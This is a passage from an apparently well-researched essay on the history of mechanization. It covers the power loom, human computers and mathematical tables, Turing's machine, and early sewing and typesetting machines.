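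He went to see how other people wove only after this. Astonished at how easy their methods were compared with his, he redesigned the loom. An 1843 memoir of Cartwright, in an edition by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, describes the later versions. The warp now lay flat, as on a handloom. A crank swung the lathe. Projections on a turning axle worked treadles, which pulled strings that knocked the shuttle from side to side. The memoir's compiler remembered that it amused Cartwright's children to watch him walk up and down the room, imitating a weaver throwing a shuttle.

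Cartwright designed the power loom twice, first without knowing the handloom and then after studying it. Later builders developed the second design, which was much closer to the handloom. This is strong evidence against any general rule that machines succeed by abandoning the form of what they replace. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the first loom was also the first machine he had ever built, and a better mechanic might have made an upright loom work. He had also found the main sequence of steps by reasoning alone, but he learned from the weavers how to arrange the parts so that each step took little force.

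In the power loom, a crank and an axle moved the lathe and the treadles directly, so the machine didn't need to copy the weaver's arms and legs. It did copy parts of the handloom. According to EBSCO's *Patenting of the Steam-Powered Loom*, the basic design stayed the same until the middle of the twentieth century, when makers began to replace the shuttle with small projectiles and later with jets of air or water. The resemblance to hand tools that Marx expected to fade lasted more than 150 years in weaving.

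### Dressing the warp and stopping the loom

Cartwright's loom could weave long before it was profitable. He set up a factory at Doncaster with about twenty looms. A bull drove them until Cartwright installed a steam engine in 1788 or 1789. The factory never made a profit, which the memoir attributes to his inexperience in business and the jealousy of established manufacturers, but there was also a technical problem. A hand weaver dressed a short length of warp, wove it and then dressed the next. A power loom worked this way had to stop for each dressing. Guest lists this delay and poor yarn among the problems of a steam-driven weaving factory that a Mr Grimshaw built in Manchester in about 1790 and that soon burned down.

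According to Grace's Guide, Cartwright tried dressing the warp both before it went into the loom and while the loom ran, and both methods failed. In 1803 William Radcliffe, a manufacturer, and his assistant Thomas Johnson produced machines that prepared the whole warp in advance. Other inventors, such as William Horrocks, improved the loom itself. Spartacus Educational's *Power Loom* records that he patented a better way of winding on the cloth in 1802. Guest reports that each steam loom needed its own weaver before Johnson's dressing frame, but that by 1823 a boy or girl of fourteen or fifteen could manage two. The copied loom became profitable only after mill owners moved dressing from the weaver to a separate machine with its own workers.

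By Guest's figures, a very good hand weaver made two pieces of shirting a week, and a fifteen-year-old with steam looms made seven. But the fifteen-year-old's output also depended on the work of everyone else in the factory. In Guest's example, a factory with 200 looms and 125 workers made 700 pieces a week, or 5.6 per worker. Few hand weavers were as good as the one he chose, though. Many were children, or women who also cooked and cleaned, and he estimated that matching the factory would take 875 handlooms, each making 0.8 of a piece a week. A factory worker therefore produced nearly three times as much as a very good hand weaver and seven times as much as an ordinary handloom did. Guest greatly admired the steam loom, so these ratios may overstate its advantage.

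A hand weaver could see a thread break and stop, but a power loom kept going, and a weaver minding two of them might be looking at the other one. Cartwright had anticipated this problem, and in May 1786 he wrote to a friend that he had completed an apparatus to stop the loom when a warp or weft thread broke. In 1791 an inventor named Gorton patented a device called the protector, which stopped the loom if the shuttle failed to reach its box. Without it, the reed could drive a stranded shuttle into the warp and break hundreds of threads.

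The weft fork, from the 1830s, stopped the loom when the weft broke or ran out. Without it, the loom kept beating without laying any thread until the weaver noticed and wound it back. Bessen assumes that noticing took four seconds for each loom a weaver minded. A weaver with four looms running at 150 passes of the shuttle a minute would notice after 16 seconds and have 40 passes to undo. The fork was therefore worth more to a weaver with many looms than to one with few.

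Even so, most American mills did not use the weft fork until the 1870s. A device that stopped the loom when a warp thread broke was harder to justify on coarse cloth. Workers had to draw each of some 1,800 threads through its own loop, and the loops made the threads break more often. The extra labour largely cancelled the gain, and the device was still uncommon in coarse weaving in 1900.

### From one loom to seven

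Bessen's main question was why output per weaver rose so much. He built a model from two sums:

loom time per yard = running time + stops for tasks + waiting for the weaver

weaver time per yard = work on stopped looms + work on running looms + watching

A weaver with more looms spends less time just watching them, but two looms are more likely to stop at once, leaving one idle while the weaver attends to the other. Bessen took the length and frequency of each task from weaving manuals, trade papers and tests on working looms in museums. Replacing an empty shuttle, for example, took 0.2 minutes every 960 passes, and mending a broken warp thread took a minute every 6,000 passes. He then checked the model against mill records. It predicted 4.0 yards per loom-hour for the Lawrence Company's mill at Lowell, Massachusetts, in 1835, and the actual figure was 3.9.

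The table gives his figures for similar coarse cloth. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Year and mill | Yards per loom-hour | Looms per weaver | Yards per weaver-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810, handloom (estimate) | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1819, Waltham | 2.1 | 1.84 | 3.9 |
| 1835, Lawrence Company | 3.9 | 1.84 | 7.2 |
| 1855, Lawrence Company | 3.8 | 3.43 | 13.0 |
| 1879, steam-powered mills | 4.13 | 6.0 | 24.8 |
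| 1901, three mills | 5.1 | 7.3 | 37.2 |

Output per weaver-hour rose about 25-fold because each power loom produced 3.4 times as much as a handloom and each weaver tended 7.3 times as many looms. The change in the weaver's job therefore contributed more to the gain than the higher output of each loom.

Higher wages gave owners a reason to assign each weaver more looms, but Bessen calculates that cheaper capital relative to labour explains an increase of only 12 percent in looms per weaver. The inventions explain roughly a doubling. He attributes most of the rest to learning, and his best evidence comes from Lowell, where the mills moved their weavers from two looms to three in 1842. The weavers could not keep up, so the mills slowed the looms by about 15 percent. About a year and a half later the looms were back at their old speed, and output per loom had almost recovered. The payroll records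 also show that beginners with three or four looms took longer to become proficient than earlier beginners with two. Output per weaver at the Lawrence mill grew by 2.9 percent a year from 1835 to 1855, and Bessen attributes 2.5 percentage points of that to learning and at most 0.3 to inventions.

The published version, *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen 2012), adds that better workers spent less time monitoring their looms. *Labour repression & the Indo-Japanese divergence* (Pseudoerasmus 2017), an essay by an economic history blogger, reports its figures. A power-loom weaver in New England spent 70 to 75 percent of the time watching the looms early in the nineteenth century, but only about 20 percent by 1900, when tending eight looms. The task times in the 2008 version give similar shares. In the Lawrence mill in 1835, they total about 15 minutes of work an hour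 for each weaver, which leaves three-quarters of the hour for watching. For a weaver with 7.3 looms in 1901, they total roughly 40 to 55 minutes, depending on how much helpers did. The two versions agree less well on the total growth in output, which Pseudoerasmus reports as 50-fold.

Pseudoerasmus sees these figures as evidence of harder work. Each time a loom became easier to mind, the employer added another, so the weaver had no less to do. Bessen accepts that weavers may have worked harder, but doubts that effort explains the growth. If it did, output should have been highest in June and July 1842, when weavers already had the third loom and the mills had not yet cut piece rates. But output didn't clearly rise until early 1844. That timing supports learning as the explanation, at least at Lowell. Still, someone busy for 45 minutes of each hour is working harder than someone busy for 15,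 however skilled both are.

Workers' consent also mattered. In 1910, weavers in India and Japan minded about two looms each, on much the same machines. By the early 1930s, Japanese weavers minded six and Indian weavers still minded two. Pseudoerasmus argues that Indian workers could refuse more looms and Japanese workers could not. When a mill in Madras bought expensive automatic looms, its weavers would accept only four to six each, which made the looms unprofitable. Japanese weavers minded 20 to 25. The number of looms per weaver depended on training and bargaining as well as on the machine.

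### Why hand weavers first grew in number

The power loom followed a boom in hand weaving. In the late eighteenth century, spinning machines made cotton yarn cheap, which raised demand for hand weavers, as railways later did for horses. Cotton grew from about 1 percent of Britain's national income in the early 1780s to at least 7 percent by 1813. MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a summary of research by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, reports that in 1806 hand weavers earned about twice as much as workers in cotton factories and worked at home or in small workshops at hours they chose.

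By 1820 handloom weavers earned 25 percent less than factory workers. Their real wages eventually fell to about a quarter of their peak and then kept falling. Yet their number did not begin to drop until the 1830s, more than ten years after their pay collapsed. In 1820 there were twice as many handloom weavers as cotton factory workers, including spinners, and they remained the larger group until 1833.

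Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse to the spread of the power loom between 1800 and 1820, but there were probably too few power looms to explain the early years. Guest counted about 2,000 around Manchester and Stockport in 1818 and 5,732 in 1821, and estimated at least 10,000 in Great Britain in 1823. By his figures, a power loom did the work of about 4.4 handlooms, so 10,000 replaced about 44,000, when there were hundreds of thousands of hand weavers. (Manchester manufacturers had told Parliament years earlier that several thousand of Cartwright's looms were at work there, but they were supporting his request for a reward.) The trade had probably attracted too many people during the boom, since plain weaving was easy to learn. Power looms better explain why wages kept falling after 1820 and never recovered.

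Hand weavers had several reasons to stay in a failing trade. Many disliked the discipline and dangerous conditions of the factories, which were not growing fast enough to employ them all. Lancashire, where many of them lived, had no other booming industry. Spinning already used machines, and repairing power looms employed few people. The weavers' low pay probably also helped handlooms survive, because a manufacturer who could hire a weaver cheaply had less reason to buy a power loom.

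### Silk factories in Japan

The British figures describe whole trades, so they cannot be used to distinguish weavers whose employers bought power looms from those whose employers were driven out of business by competitors. Kawaguchi, Okazaki and Zhu (2025), in *Factory Automation, Labor Demand, and Market Dynamics*, could make this distinction for Fukui, a Japanese prefecture that exported plain silk cloth. Between 1905 and 1914, the number of power looms in Fukui rose from almost none to more than 7,000, while handlooms fell from a peak of over 10,000 to around 2,000. Many of Fukui's weavers already worked in factories before the power looms arrived, so it is easier to separate the effects of the power loom from those of factory work than in Britain.

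The economists used yearly records of 1,317 factories with ten or more workers. They compared each factory that adopted power looms with others in the same town or village that had not, before and after the change. The comparison therefore excluded the effects of anything that affected a whole village in a given year, such as a poor harvest or a rise in orders. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption.

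Factories that adopted power looms employed as many women as before, relative to their neighbours. They had averaged about 21 women each, nearly all weavers. The number of men, who set up and repaired the machines, rose from an average of 3.3 to about 5. The number of children may have fallen slightly, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. Wages for men and women rose by about 10 percent, although each weaver produced two to three times as much cloth. Employers kept most of the gain by paying power-loom weavers about half the old rate per piece.

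The women's work changed even though their number did not. Each had operated one handloom but now minded two or more power looms, supplying thread, watching for faults and knotting broken ends. In earlier research on the same industry, Okazaki describes this as a shift from routine to non-routine tasks. A writer noted in 1913 that women who had trained on handlooms adapted better to the new machines. Bessen, in *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?*, likewise found that power looms in the American cotton industry made some of the weavers' skills unnecessary but made the others more valuable.

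Across Fukui, however, women's employment in the industry fell by 20 to 30 percent. Kawaguchi and colleagues trace the losses to factories that closed, especially those with low wages and low output per worker. Power-loom factories made more uniform cloth and could pay more, so handloom factories lost customers and workers. In the simplest estimate, a village that went from no power looms to full adoption lost 1.1 factories, from an average of 5.3. The loss was 2.6 in an estimate that uses the opening of new power stations to isolate the effect of electricity. By the end of the period the average village was about 70 percent of the way to full adoption, which implies that it lost about 15 or 34 percent of its factories, depending on the estimate. Closures could therefore explain anywhere from about half of the fall in employment to all of it.

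The records give the number of workers but not their names. Most of the women were under 25 and stayed only a few years before marrying, so a factory could still have 21 weavers after some of the original ones had left. The data also leave out people who wove at home and factories with fewer than ten workers, so a factory that shrank below ten would look as if it had closed.

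## Human computers and calculating machines

Until the 1950s, a "computer" in the English-speaking world was usually a person who calculated for a living. People said "electronic digital computer" when they meant a machine, as the historian Herbert Bruderer explains in Communications of the ACM. Observatories, insurance companies, census offices and armies employed human computers. The first machines to take over their work copied their arithmetic closely. Later machines worked differently and made the human computers' main product, the printed table, unnecessary.

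A mathematical table lists the values of a function so that users can look them up instead of calculating them. Tables of logarithms were especially useful because adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product, which turns a long multiplication into one addition and a few look-ups. *The Calculating Engine*, an 1834 article by the science writer Dionysius Lardner, lists surveyors, builders, miners, insurers and, above all, navigators among those who needed tables. Lardner also mentions the astronomer Bouvard, who calculated tides for Laplace and squared every sine he needed because he did not know that someone had already published the squares.

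### De Prony's logarithm workshop

In the 1790s France's revolutionary government wanted new mathematical tables to suit its decimal measures, which divided a right angle into 100 parts instead of 90. It gave the work to Gaspard de Prony, the engineer in charge of the national land survey, who realized that he would not live long enough to finish by the old methods. In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, de Prony recalled opening Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* at the chapter on pin-making. He decided "to manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins".

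De Prony divided his staff into three groups. Four or five mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight experienced calculators turned the formulas into numbers and filled in the top line of each sheet. Seventy or eighty others, who only had to know how to add and subtract, filled in the other 99 lines, each doing 900 to 1,000 sums a day. At most 1 percent of the 2.3 million numbers came directly from the formulas, and the third group produced the rest by adding and subtracting. The workers did every calculation twice to reveal mistakes. De Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors tended to come from the workers with the most limited intelligence.

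De Prony's staff numbers are probably too high. Calculating 2.3 million numbers twice takes about 4.6 million sums, which seventy people doing 900 each a day would finish in 73 working days. He says the work took a little under two years, and at that rate about ten people could have done it in that time. Surviving staff lists suggest that no more than 20 or 25 computers worked at once.

In *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, Daston (2017) thinks that the second group deserves the most attention. Its members broke difficult mathematics into steps so simple that people could carry them out without understanding the mathematics. Nobody in the workshop used anything more complicated than a quill pen, but the division of labour had already produced work that a machine might do.

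### Making a table by addition alone

The third group used the method of differences. Charles Babbage later demonstrated it with the formula x² + x + 41.

| x | x² + x + 41 | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | | |
| 1 | 43 | 2 | |
| 2 | 47 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 8 | 2 |

Each first difference is a value minus the value above it, and each second difference is a first difference minus the one above it. The second difference is always 2, because going from x to x + 1 raises the formula's value by 2x + 2, and that increase grows by 2 at every step. Someone who has the bottom line of the table can therefore find the next value without squaring anything. Adding 2 to 8 gives 10, and adding 10 to 61 gives 71, the value of the formula when x is 5.

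The Computer History Museum's *How it Works* explains that the method of differences works for any polynomial. If the highest power is x³, the third difference is constant, and each new value takes three additions. Logarithms and sines are not polynomials, but over a short stretch a polynomial can match them to as many decimal places as a table needs. The match gets worse further along, so de Prony's second group had to supply new starting numbers at regular intervals.

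In this method, a mistake carries forward into later values. If someone writes 7 instead of 6 as the third first difference and continues from there, the next values come out as 54, 63 and 74 instead of 53, 61 and 71. This makes it easy to check a page by its last number. If that number matches a separately calculated value, the whole page is almost certainly right, since only mistakes that cancel out would go unnoticed.

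### Babbage's engine

Babbage built a small machine to do these additions and described it in *Babbage's Letter to Sir Humphry Davy* (1822). When it tabulated x² + x + 41, a friend writing down the results kept ahead of it at first, but once the values reached four digits, the machine was at least as fast as the writer. In one trial it produced thirty values in two and a half minutes, or about 33 digits a minute. In another it reached 44 digits a minute, and Babbage doubted that many people could copy at that speed for hours.

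He then worked out how a full-sized engine would have changed de Prony's workshop. The formulas already existed, so one or two mathematicians would be enough. The second group would give its starting numbers to the engine, and a few superintendents would replace the third group. By his count, the staff would fall from 96 to 12. He based this on de Prony's doubtful staff numbers, so the real reduction would have been smaller. He also expected the second group to have less work, because an engine could carry the calculation three or four times as far from each set of starting numbers.

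The engine copied the third group's sequence of steps almost exactly. But Babbage also wanted it to set its results in type, which was a printer's job, because many errors entered a table after the computers had finished it. A friend had corrected more than five hundred errors in one set of French astronomical tables, most of them apparently the printer's. Such errors were dangerous because two computers working independently from the same faulty table would get the same wrong answer, a problem that can also arise when one AI model checks another.

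Lardner counted more than 3,700 acknowledged errors in forty volumes of tables, or about 90 a volume. In *Automatic Computation*, a study of Babbage's methods, Swade warns against using this count to judge how unreliable the tables were in practice, because Lardner ignored the corrections users had made over decades and played up the errors to entertain lecture audiences. Leading astronomers, including George Airy in England, rejected Babbage's engine as a way of making tables.

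Babbage's project collapsed in 1833, when his engineer had made about half of the 25,000 parts. In 2002, the Science Museum in London completed a machine based on one of his later designs. Babbage had admitted in 1822 that an engine's output would probably not repay its cost for a long time, and human computers remained the cheaper way to fill a table.

### Computing rooms and desk calculators

Most computing offices divided the work less finely than de Prony had. From 1767, employees working at home produced the navigation tables in Britain's *Nautical Almanac*. Each calculated a whole month of the moon's positions or the tides, following written instructions on printed forms. A second person, the "anti-computer", repeated the month's calculations independently, and a "comparer" looked for differences between their results.

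In 1831 the almanac moved the work to a London office. William Dunkin, the only one of its human computers who had worked from home to move with it, regretted losing his independence for the rest of his life. His son Edwin started at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in 1838, aged seventeen, and worked from eight in the morning until eight at night with an hour for dinner. Daston compares bringing computers into offices with the textile industry, where employers also gathered workers in one building before they had powered machines.

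Reliable calculating machines came much later. The first commercially successful one, the Arithmometer, dates from 1820, but its makers sold only 500 between 1821 and 1865. It was expensive, broke down often and took skill to operate. About 18,000 were in use by 1910. Yet a 1933 survey of calculating machines found that scientists still mostly worked with pen, paper and tables.

By then the *Nautical Almanac* had begun to mechanize under its superintendent, Leslie Comrie. In 1928 he asked to rent a Hollerith machine, which added up numbers from punched cards, to calculate the positions of the moon. The old method cost £500 a year, and the new one would cost £607 at first, including £234 for the women who would punch the cards and run the machine. They had to punch twelve million figures onto 300,000 cards before the machine could start the calculations.

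The machines also changed how the office divided its work. Comrie could once tell one experienced man to "Do the Moon Transit" and receive pages ready for the printer four or five months later. Now six or seven people shared that calculation and needed 100 to 120 sets of instructions between them. Preparation took 20 to 30 percent of the whole calculation, and the almanac was a year behind schedule. Two women who used desk calculators each needed three months of private teaching from Comrie. Two older men, brothers whom he trusted to proofread tables, were too set in their habits to use machines.

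The new methods still cost at least 20 percent less than the old ones. Part of the saving came from replacing well-paid human computers with junior staff, many of them unmarried women on low pay, so this figure does not measure how much the machines saved by themselves. Georges Bolle, who introduced punched cards at a French railway company in the same years, followed the rule "First organize, then mechanize" and also hired women because they were cheap.

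Daston argues that calculating machines shifted mental effort to other people and other tasks, rather than relieving people of it as inventors had promised. Bolle found that an operator could punch cards for at most six and a half hours a day, and for no more than fourteen days in a row each month. In that time she punched about 300 cards of 45 columns each. Psychologists who studied women operating accounting machines for French railways in 1931 counted sixteen steps in each calculation. The operators' movements became automatic with practice, but they had to stay attentive to keep checking the machine and the papers. People who calculated by hand had complained of the same strain. In 1837 the almanac's computers refused to work an extra hour, protesting that their normal day was already long enough for such tedious work.

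A desk calculator needed one person's full attention because it could not detect when its operator entered a wrong number. In weaving, by contrast, power looms that stopped themselves when a thread broke let each weaver watch more looms.

Calculating machines were already moving away from human methods of arithmetic. The Seguin calculator multiplied by treating each number as a sum of powers of ten, rather than by repeated addition. Babbage had expected machines to change which formulas people preferred. Swade reports that in an 1837 manuscript, Babbage reduced a formula from 35 multiplications and six additions to five multiplications and one addition.

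### The Mathematical Tables Project

The largest computing room, the Mathematical Tables Project, used very few machines. It opened in New York in 1938 as part of a US government programme to give work to the unemployed. At its peak it had about 450 human computers and, according to MAA's *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, twelve mathematicians. Few of the computers had finished high school. Gertrude Blanch, who had a doctorate in mathematics but had been unable to find work as a mathematician, planned the calculations.

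Blanch's committee divided the work by type of arithmetic. According to *Prehistory*, a short history by NIST, the US standards institute, most of the staff only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and only one or two people did division. The computers did not understand negative numbers, so they wrote positive numbers in black pencil and negative ones in red. A sign on the wall said that black plus black made black and red plus red made red. When the colours differed, they passed the sheet to another group. Because different people did different operations, this was closer to Smith's pin factory than de Prony's workshop had been.

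A separate group then checked the results. Blanch also had a way to find typing errors in the finished manuscript. In an interview described in Geek Feminism's *Wednesday Geek Woman* (2011), she explained that the staff tested whether the numbers changed smoothly. In Babbage's table, for example, typing 35 instead of 53 would change the first differences from 6 and 8 to −12 and 26, an obvious error. This test can also catch copying mistakes, which a second calculation cannot.

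The checks seem to have worked. *The Mathematical Tables Project*, an account by the US National Security Agency, says that users found few errors, if any, in the published volumes. Nobody recorded how many mistakes the checkers caught or missed, so the error rate is unknown. But the scarcity of reported errors shows that untrained people could produce very accurate tables if others planned and checked the work well.

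Desk calculators were already common in 1938, and the relief programme wanted to employ as many people as possible, so the project does not show that hand calculation could compete with machines. Blanch and her colleagues reserved their few second-hand adding machines for calculating starting values and checking results, where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Turing's human computer

Two years before the project opened, the mathematician Alan Turing described in general terms what such workers did. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) asked which numbers a person could calculate by following fixed rules. The "computer" in his argument is a person with a pencil and squared paper.

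Turing described a person calculating and left out everything that did not affect the result. A child's arithmetic book uses the page in two dimensions, but the same work can be done on a tape, a single row of squares. The person needs only a limited set of symbols, because an unlimited set would include some too alike to tell apart. A person can also take in only a few symbols at once; Turing points out that nobody can tell fifteen nines in a row from sixteen at a glance. The number of "states of mind" is limited too. What the person does next depends only on the current state of mind and the symbols in view. The person can change one symbol or look at a nearby square, and may then enter a new state of mind.

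Turing then wrote: "We may now construct a machine to do the work of this computer." Each state of mind becomes a numbered condition of the machine. One of his examples writes 0 and 1 alternately, with a blank square after each. It has four conditions:

1. Write 0, move one square right and go to condition 2.
2. Move one square right and go to condition 3.
3. Write 1, move one square right and go to condition 4.
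4. Move one square right and go back to condition 1.

Turing gave a second argument for readers who might doubt that a state of mind is definite enough to build into a machine. Epstein and Carnielli (1989) reprint it in *Turing and Post on Computability*. Suppose the person stops after every step and leaves a note saying how to continue. The note replaces the state of mind, and a machine can follow a note. The logician Emil Post independently reached a similar description in the same year. In his version, a worker moves along a row of boxes, marking them, erasing marks and checking whether a box is marked.

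Turing also showed that one machine, the universal machine, could do the work of all the others. Its tape begins with a coded list of another machine's rules, and it looks up each step in the list. Changing the list changes the task. The universal machine is the theoretical model of the general-purpose computer, and Turing arrived at it by analysing a person at work. He left out the body and kept only the parts of the mind needed to follow the rules. If copying the sequence of steps counts as copying the person, his machine counts against the idea that general-purpose machines owe little to the performers they replace.

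The person Turing described was already working by rule, like de Prony's third group, so the argument does not cover how de Prony's mathematicians chose their formulas. The paper was a proof about what is possible, not a plan for a practical machine. Engineers did not build computers that moved along a tape one square at a time.

### From decimal counters to stored programs

During the Second World War, human computers could keep up with punched-card machines for a while. At Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the atomic bomb, the physicist Richard Feynman arranged a race between a team of people and a room of IBM machines doing the same calculation. The two sides were level for two days. On the third day the machines pulled ahead because the people had tired, according to a review in The New Atlantis of David Alan Grier's history *When Computers Were Human*. Grier adds that a machine's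 speed was wasted if its operator needed days to prepare it. People were therefore most competitive on short calculations and on problems that kept changing.

ENIAC, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania completed in 1945 to calculate the paths of shells, was far faster but had the same weakness. Though electronic, it handled numbers much as Babbage's engine had. It held each decimal digit in a ring of ten electronic circuits, with one on at any time. Each pulse moved the "on" position one place round the ring, and passing from 9 to 0 sent a carry to the next digit, like a wheel in an adding machine. Operators had to set switches and plug in cables for each new problem, which could take days.

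The next generation of machines dropped both features. They held numbers in binary, using only the digits 0 and 1, because an electronic circuit is most reliable when it has two states. Ten on-off circuits arranged in a ring can represent ten values, but the same ten circuits can represent 1,024 values in binary. Babbage had considered several other number bases but kept ten, partly because it suited his gear wheels. The choice of base thus depended on the machine's parts as well as on how people counted. Binary machines still printed their results in decimal because people had to read them.

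The new machines also kept their instructions in the same memory as their numbers, as Turing's universal machine did. The first such machines ran in Manchester in 1948 and Cambridge in 1949. Loading a different program took far less time than rewiring, so one machine became useful for many kinds of calculation, and human computers lost much of the advantage that slow set-up had given them.

### The end of printed tables

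Electronic computers could produce tables faster than people could, and for some years they helped to do so. But most users had consulted tables only because they needed one value and looking it up was quicker than working it out.

De Prony had already found that calculating again could be faster than reusing old results. When a minister asked for a pocket edition, he had his staff calculate the shorter tables from scratch. Working in duplicate, they finished in nine days, whereas copying the numbers out of the large volumes would have taken months and introduced errors. Electronic computers made it practical to recalculate even single values. A program that needs a sine can calculate it at once, to as many decimal places as required, so no one has to print, proofread or store a table.

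Tables took a few decades to disappear. At IBM's 1948 forum on scientific computing, Blanch spoke about calculating differences on an accounting machine, and another speaker discussed using mathematical tables with punched cards. The NSA notes that its codebreakers once looked up statistics in handbooks and now have computers calculate them as needed. *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française* (2012), a French article on de Prony's project, says that nobody had used logarithm tables for nearly half a century.

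Babbage's engine would have replaced the people who calculated mathematical tables, but not the tables themselves. Electronic computers eventually made both unnecessary, since the tables existed to save people from calculating by hand. A forecaster in 1822 who asked only how a machine might fill in de Prony's sheets would not have foreseen that the tables would become unnecessary too.

### What became of the computers

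Some human computers moved to the new machines. The engineers building ENIAC needed skilled people to prepare problems for it, and Adele Goldstine, who had done graduate work in mathematics, set up classes to train women to do this. ENIAC's first programmers were six women whose job title was "computer". After the war, Grier writes, the people who worked with such machines became "operators" and "programmers".

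Others found work in institutions that still needed calculation. When the relief programme ended in the early 1940s, some of the Mathematical Tables Project's staff went to the US Navy's Hydrographic Office and others to the wartime research office. The project later became the basis for the Institute for Numerical Analysis in Los Angeles, according to the University of Pennsylvania. These are the careers that historians could trace, and they are weak evidence of what happened to the average worker. There were six programmers and 450 human computers, most of whom knew only a little arithmetic. Preparing problems for ENIAC took much more mathematics than adding black and red numbers.

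Some human computers left the trade without being replaced by a machine. Elizabeth Webb Wilson, the top mathematics student in her class at George Washington University, calculated artillery tables during the First World War. Demand for her work had fallen by the time the war ended, decades before ENIAC, and she became a schoolteacher when she could not find another computing job.

Human computers and machines worked side by side for about ninety years, from the spread of the Arithmometer in the 1870s to at least the early 1960s. Daston suggests that calculating machines may have increased the number of people who worked on large calculations, just as railways increased the number of horses. The last stage was much shorter. In 1953, five years after stored-program computers began running, the physicist Bertram Bowden wrote that about two-thirds of the almanac's staff were still human computers,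 many of them young women with desk calculators. He thought that complete mechanization "cannot be long delayed".

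## Sewing, typesetting and spinning: trades where copies and redesigns competed

In sewing, typesetting and cotton spinning, inventors made much the same product, often in the same years, with two kinds of machine: some that followed the hand worker's movements and some that did not. These trades therefore allow a fairer test of copying than trades where only one kind reached the market. The comparison is still imperfect because the inventors also differed in skill, money and luck. The closer copies lost in sewing and typesetting, but in spinning, a machine that alternated its movements like a hand spinner still made most of Lancashire's yarn in 1907.

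### Machines that sewed like a hand

A hand-sewing needle has a point at one end and an eye at the other. A person sewing by hand pushes it all the way through the cloth, lets go, grips it on the other side, pulls the thread after it and sends it back. *The Invention of the Sewing Machine* (Cooper, 1968) describes several machines that copied this motion. Thomas Stone and James Henderson patented one in France in 1804. It had a pair of pincers on each side of the cloth, and the pairs took turns seizing and releasing an ordinary needle, as fingers do. The machine could sew curves and corners as well as straight seams, but it was never a commercial success.

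One problem was that a needle passing right through the cloth must drag all its remaining thread behind it at every stitch, so the thread has to be short. If the thread is 1 metre long and each stitch uses 5 millimetres, the needle makes 200 stitches before it needs rethreading, and pulls an average of half a metre of thread through the cloth at each stitch. With a 2-metre thread, the operator rethreads half as often, but the average pull doubles to a metre.

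Later inventors kept the pincers. In 1842 John Greenough received the first American patent specifically recorded for a sewing machine. His needle had a point at each end and the eye in the middle, so the machine did not have to turn it round. According to Invention & Technology's *Seam Stresses*, the machine was far slower than a person. Cooper doubts that anyone built more than the patent model. George Corliss patented a similar machine for leather in 1843, after a customer at his shop complained about boots that had split at the seams. The machine had two needles and made 20 stitches a minute in heavy leather. Corliss could not find backers and took a job as a draftsman, which led to the steam engines that made him famous.

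A different hand technique suited machines much better. In tambour embroidery, the worker pushes a small hook down through taut cloth, catches the thread underneath and pulls up a loop. The next loop comes up through the last one, forming a chain. The hook never leaves the worker's hand, and the thread can be as long as the worker likes. In 1830 Barthélemy Thimonnier, a French tailor who knew this embroidery well, patented a machine that joined seams the same way. By 1841 he had 80 machines sewing army clothing in Paris, but a mob of tailors broke in and destroyed them. A later version made 200 stitches a minute. Cooper calls Thimonnier the first person known to have put a sewing machine into commercial operation, and his machine, too, copied handwork.

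### The lockstitch

Between 1832 and 1834 Walter Hunt, a New York mechanic, built a machine that made a stitch no hand sewer used. Its needle had the eye at the point. Others had already tried such a needle, including Edward Chapman, who patented one for stitching ropes together in 1807. Hunt combined it with a shuttle that carried a second thread. In the form that later machines made familiar, the lockstitch works like this:

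1. The needle carries its thread down through the cloth, point and eye first.
2. As the needle starts to rise, the thread slackens and forms a loop under the cloth.
3. The shuttle carries the second thread through the loop.
4. The needle leaves the cloth, and the machine pulls both threads tight so that they lock together inside the seam.
5. The cloth moves forward by the length of one stitch.

The sewing machine never lets go of the needle. Only a small loop passes through the cloth, so the upper thread can come from a large spool. A person could make the same stitch by hand, but would have to find the loop under the cloth and pass a whole bobbin of thread through it every few millimetres. It is easier for a person to release the needle and pick it up again. A machine would need precise timing to catch a loose needle, but it can easily send a shuttle back and forth along a track.

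Cooper writes that Hunt's machine freed later inventors from the mistaken idea that a sewing machine must imitate hands and fingers. Her dates suggest that this took a while. Hunt sold his machine without patenting it, and it dropped out of sight until the lawsuits of the 1850s. Greenough and Corliss built their pincer machines about ten years after his. Since these copies came later, they did not fail merely because they were built when metalworking was cruder.

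The redesigned machines also had faults. Hunt's machine sewed only short, straight seams, so in that respect it was worse than the pincer machine of 1804. In 1845 Elias Howe, a machinist, sewed all the seams of two woollen suits on his lockstitch machine, which he patented the next year. But the cloth hung from pins on a metal plate, and the operator had to stop and rehang it whenever the plate reached the end of its run. Howe tried for three years to interest manufacturers, without success. Another lockstitch machine, patented in 1849, had a shuttle that travelled in a circle and twisted the thread a little more on each lap until it broke.

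Other inventors solved these problems within a few years. John Bachelder patented a continuous feed for the cloth in 1849. In 1851 Allen Wilson, a cabinetmaker, replaced the shuttle with a rotating hook that opened the loop of thread wide, and he soon added a bobbin that stayed still while the loop passed around it. His machine avoided wasting power on starting and stopping a shuttle at every stitch. The needle with its eye at the point made a good sewing machine possible, but it took nearly twenty more years of work to get from Hunt's machine to Wilson's.

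### The Paige Compositor and the Linotype

Before a page could be printed, a compositor had to assemble it from small pieces of metal type, each with one raised letter. He picked them out of a case one at a time, lined them up and adjusted the spaces until the line exactly filled its width, a step called justification. After printing, he returned every piece to its compartment. According to a nineteenth-century account reproduced by Paekakariki Press, an ordinarily expert man set and justified 1,200 to 1,500 letters an hour, but only about 1,000 when the time for putting them back was included. Returning type took between a sixth and a third of his working time.

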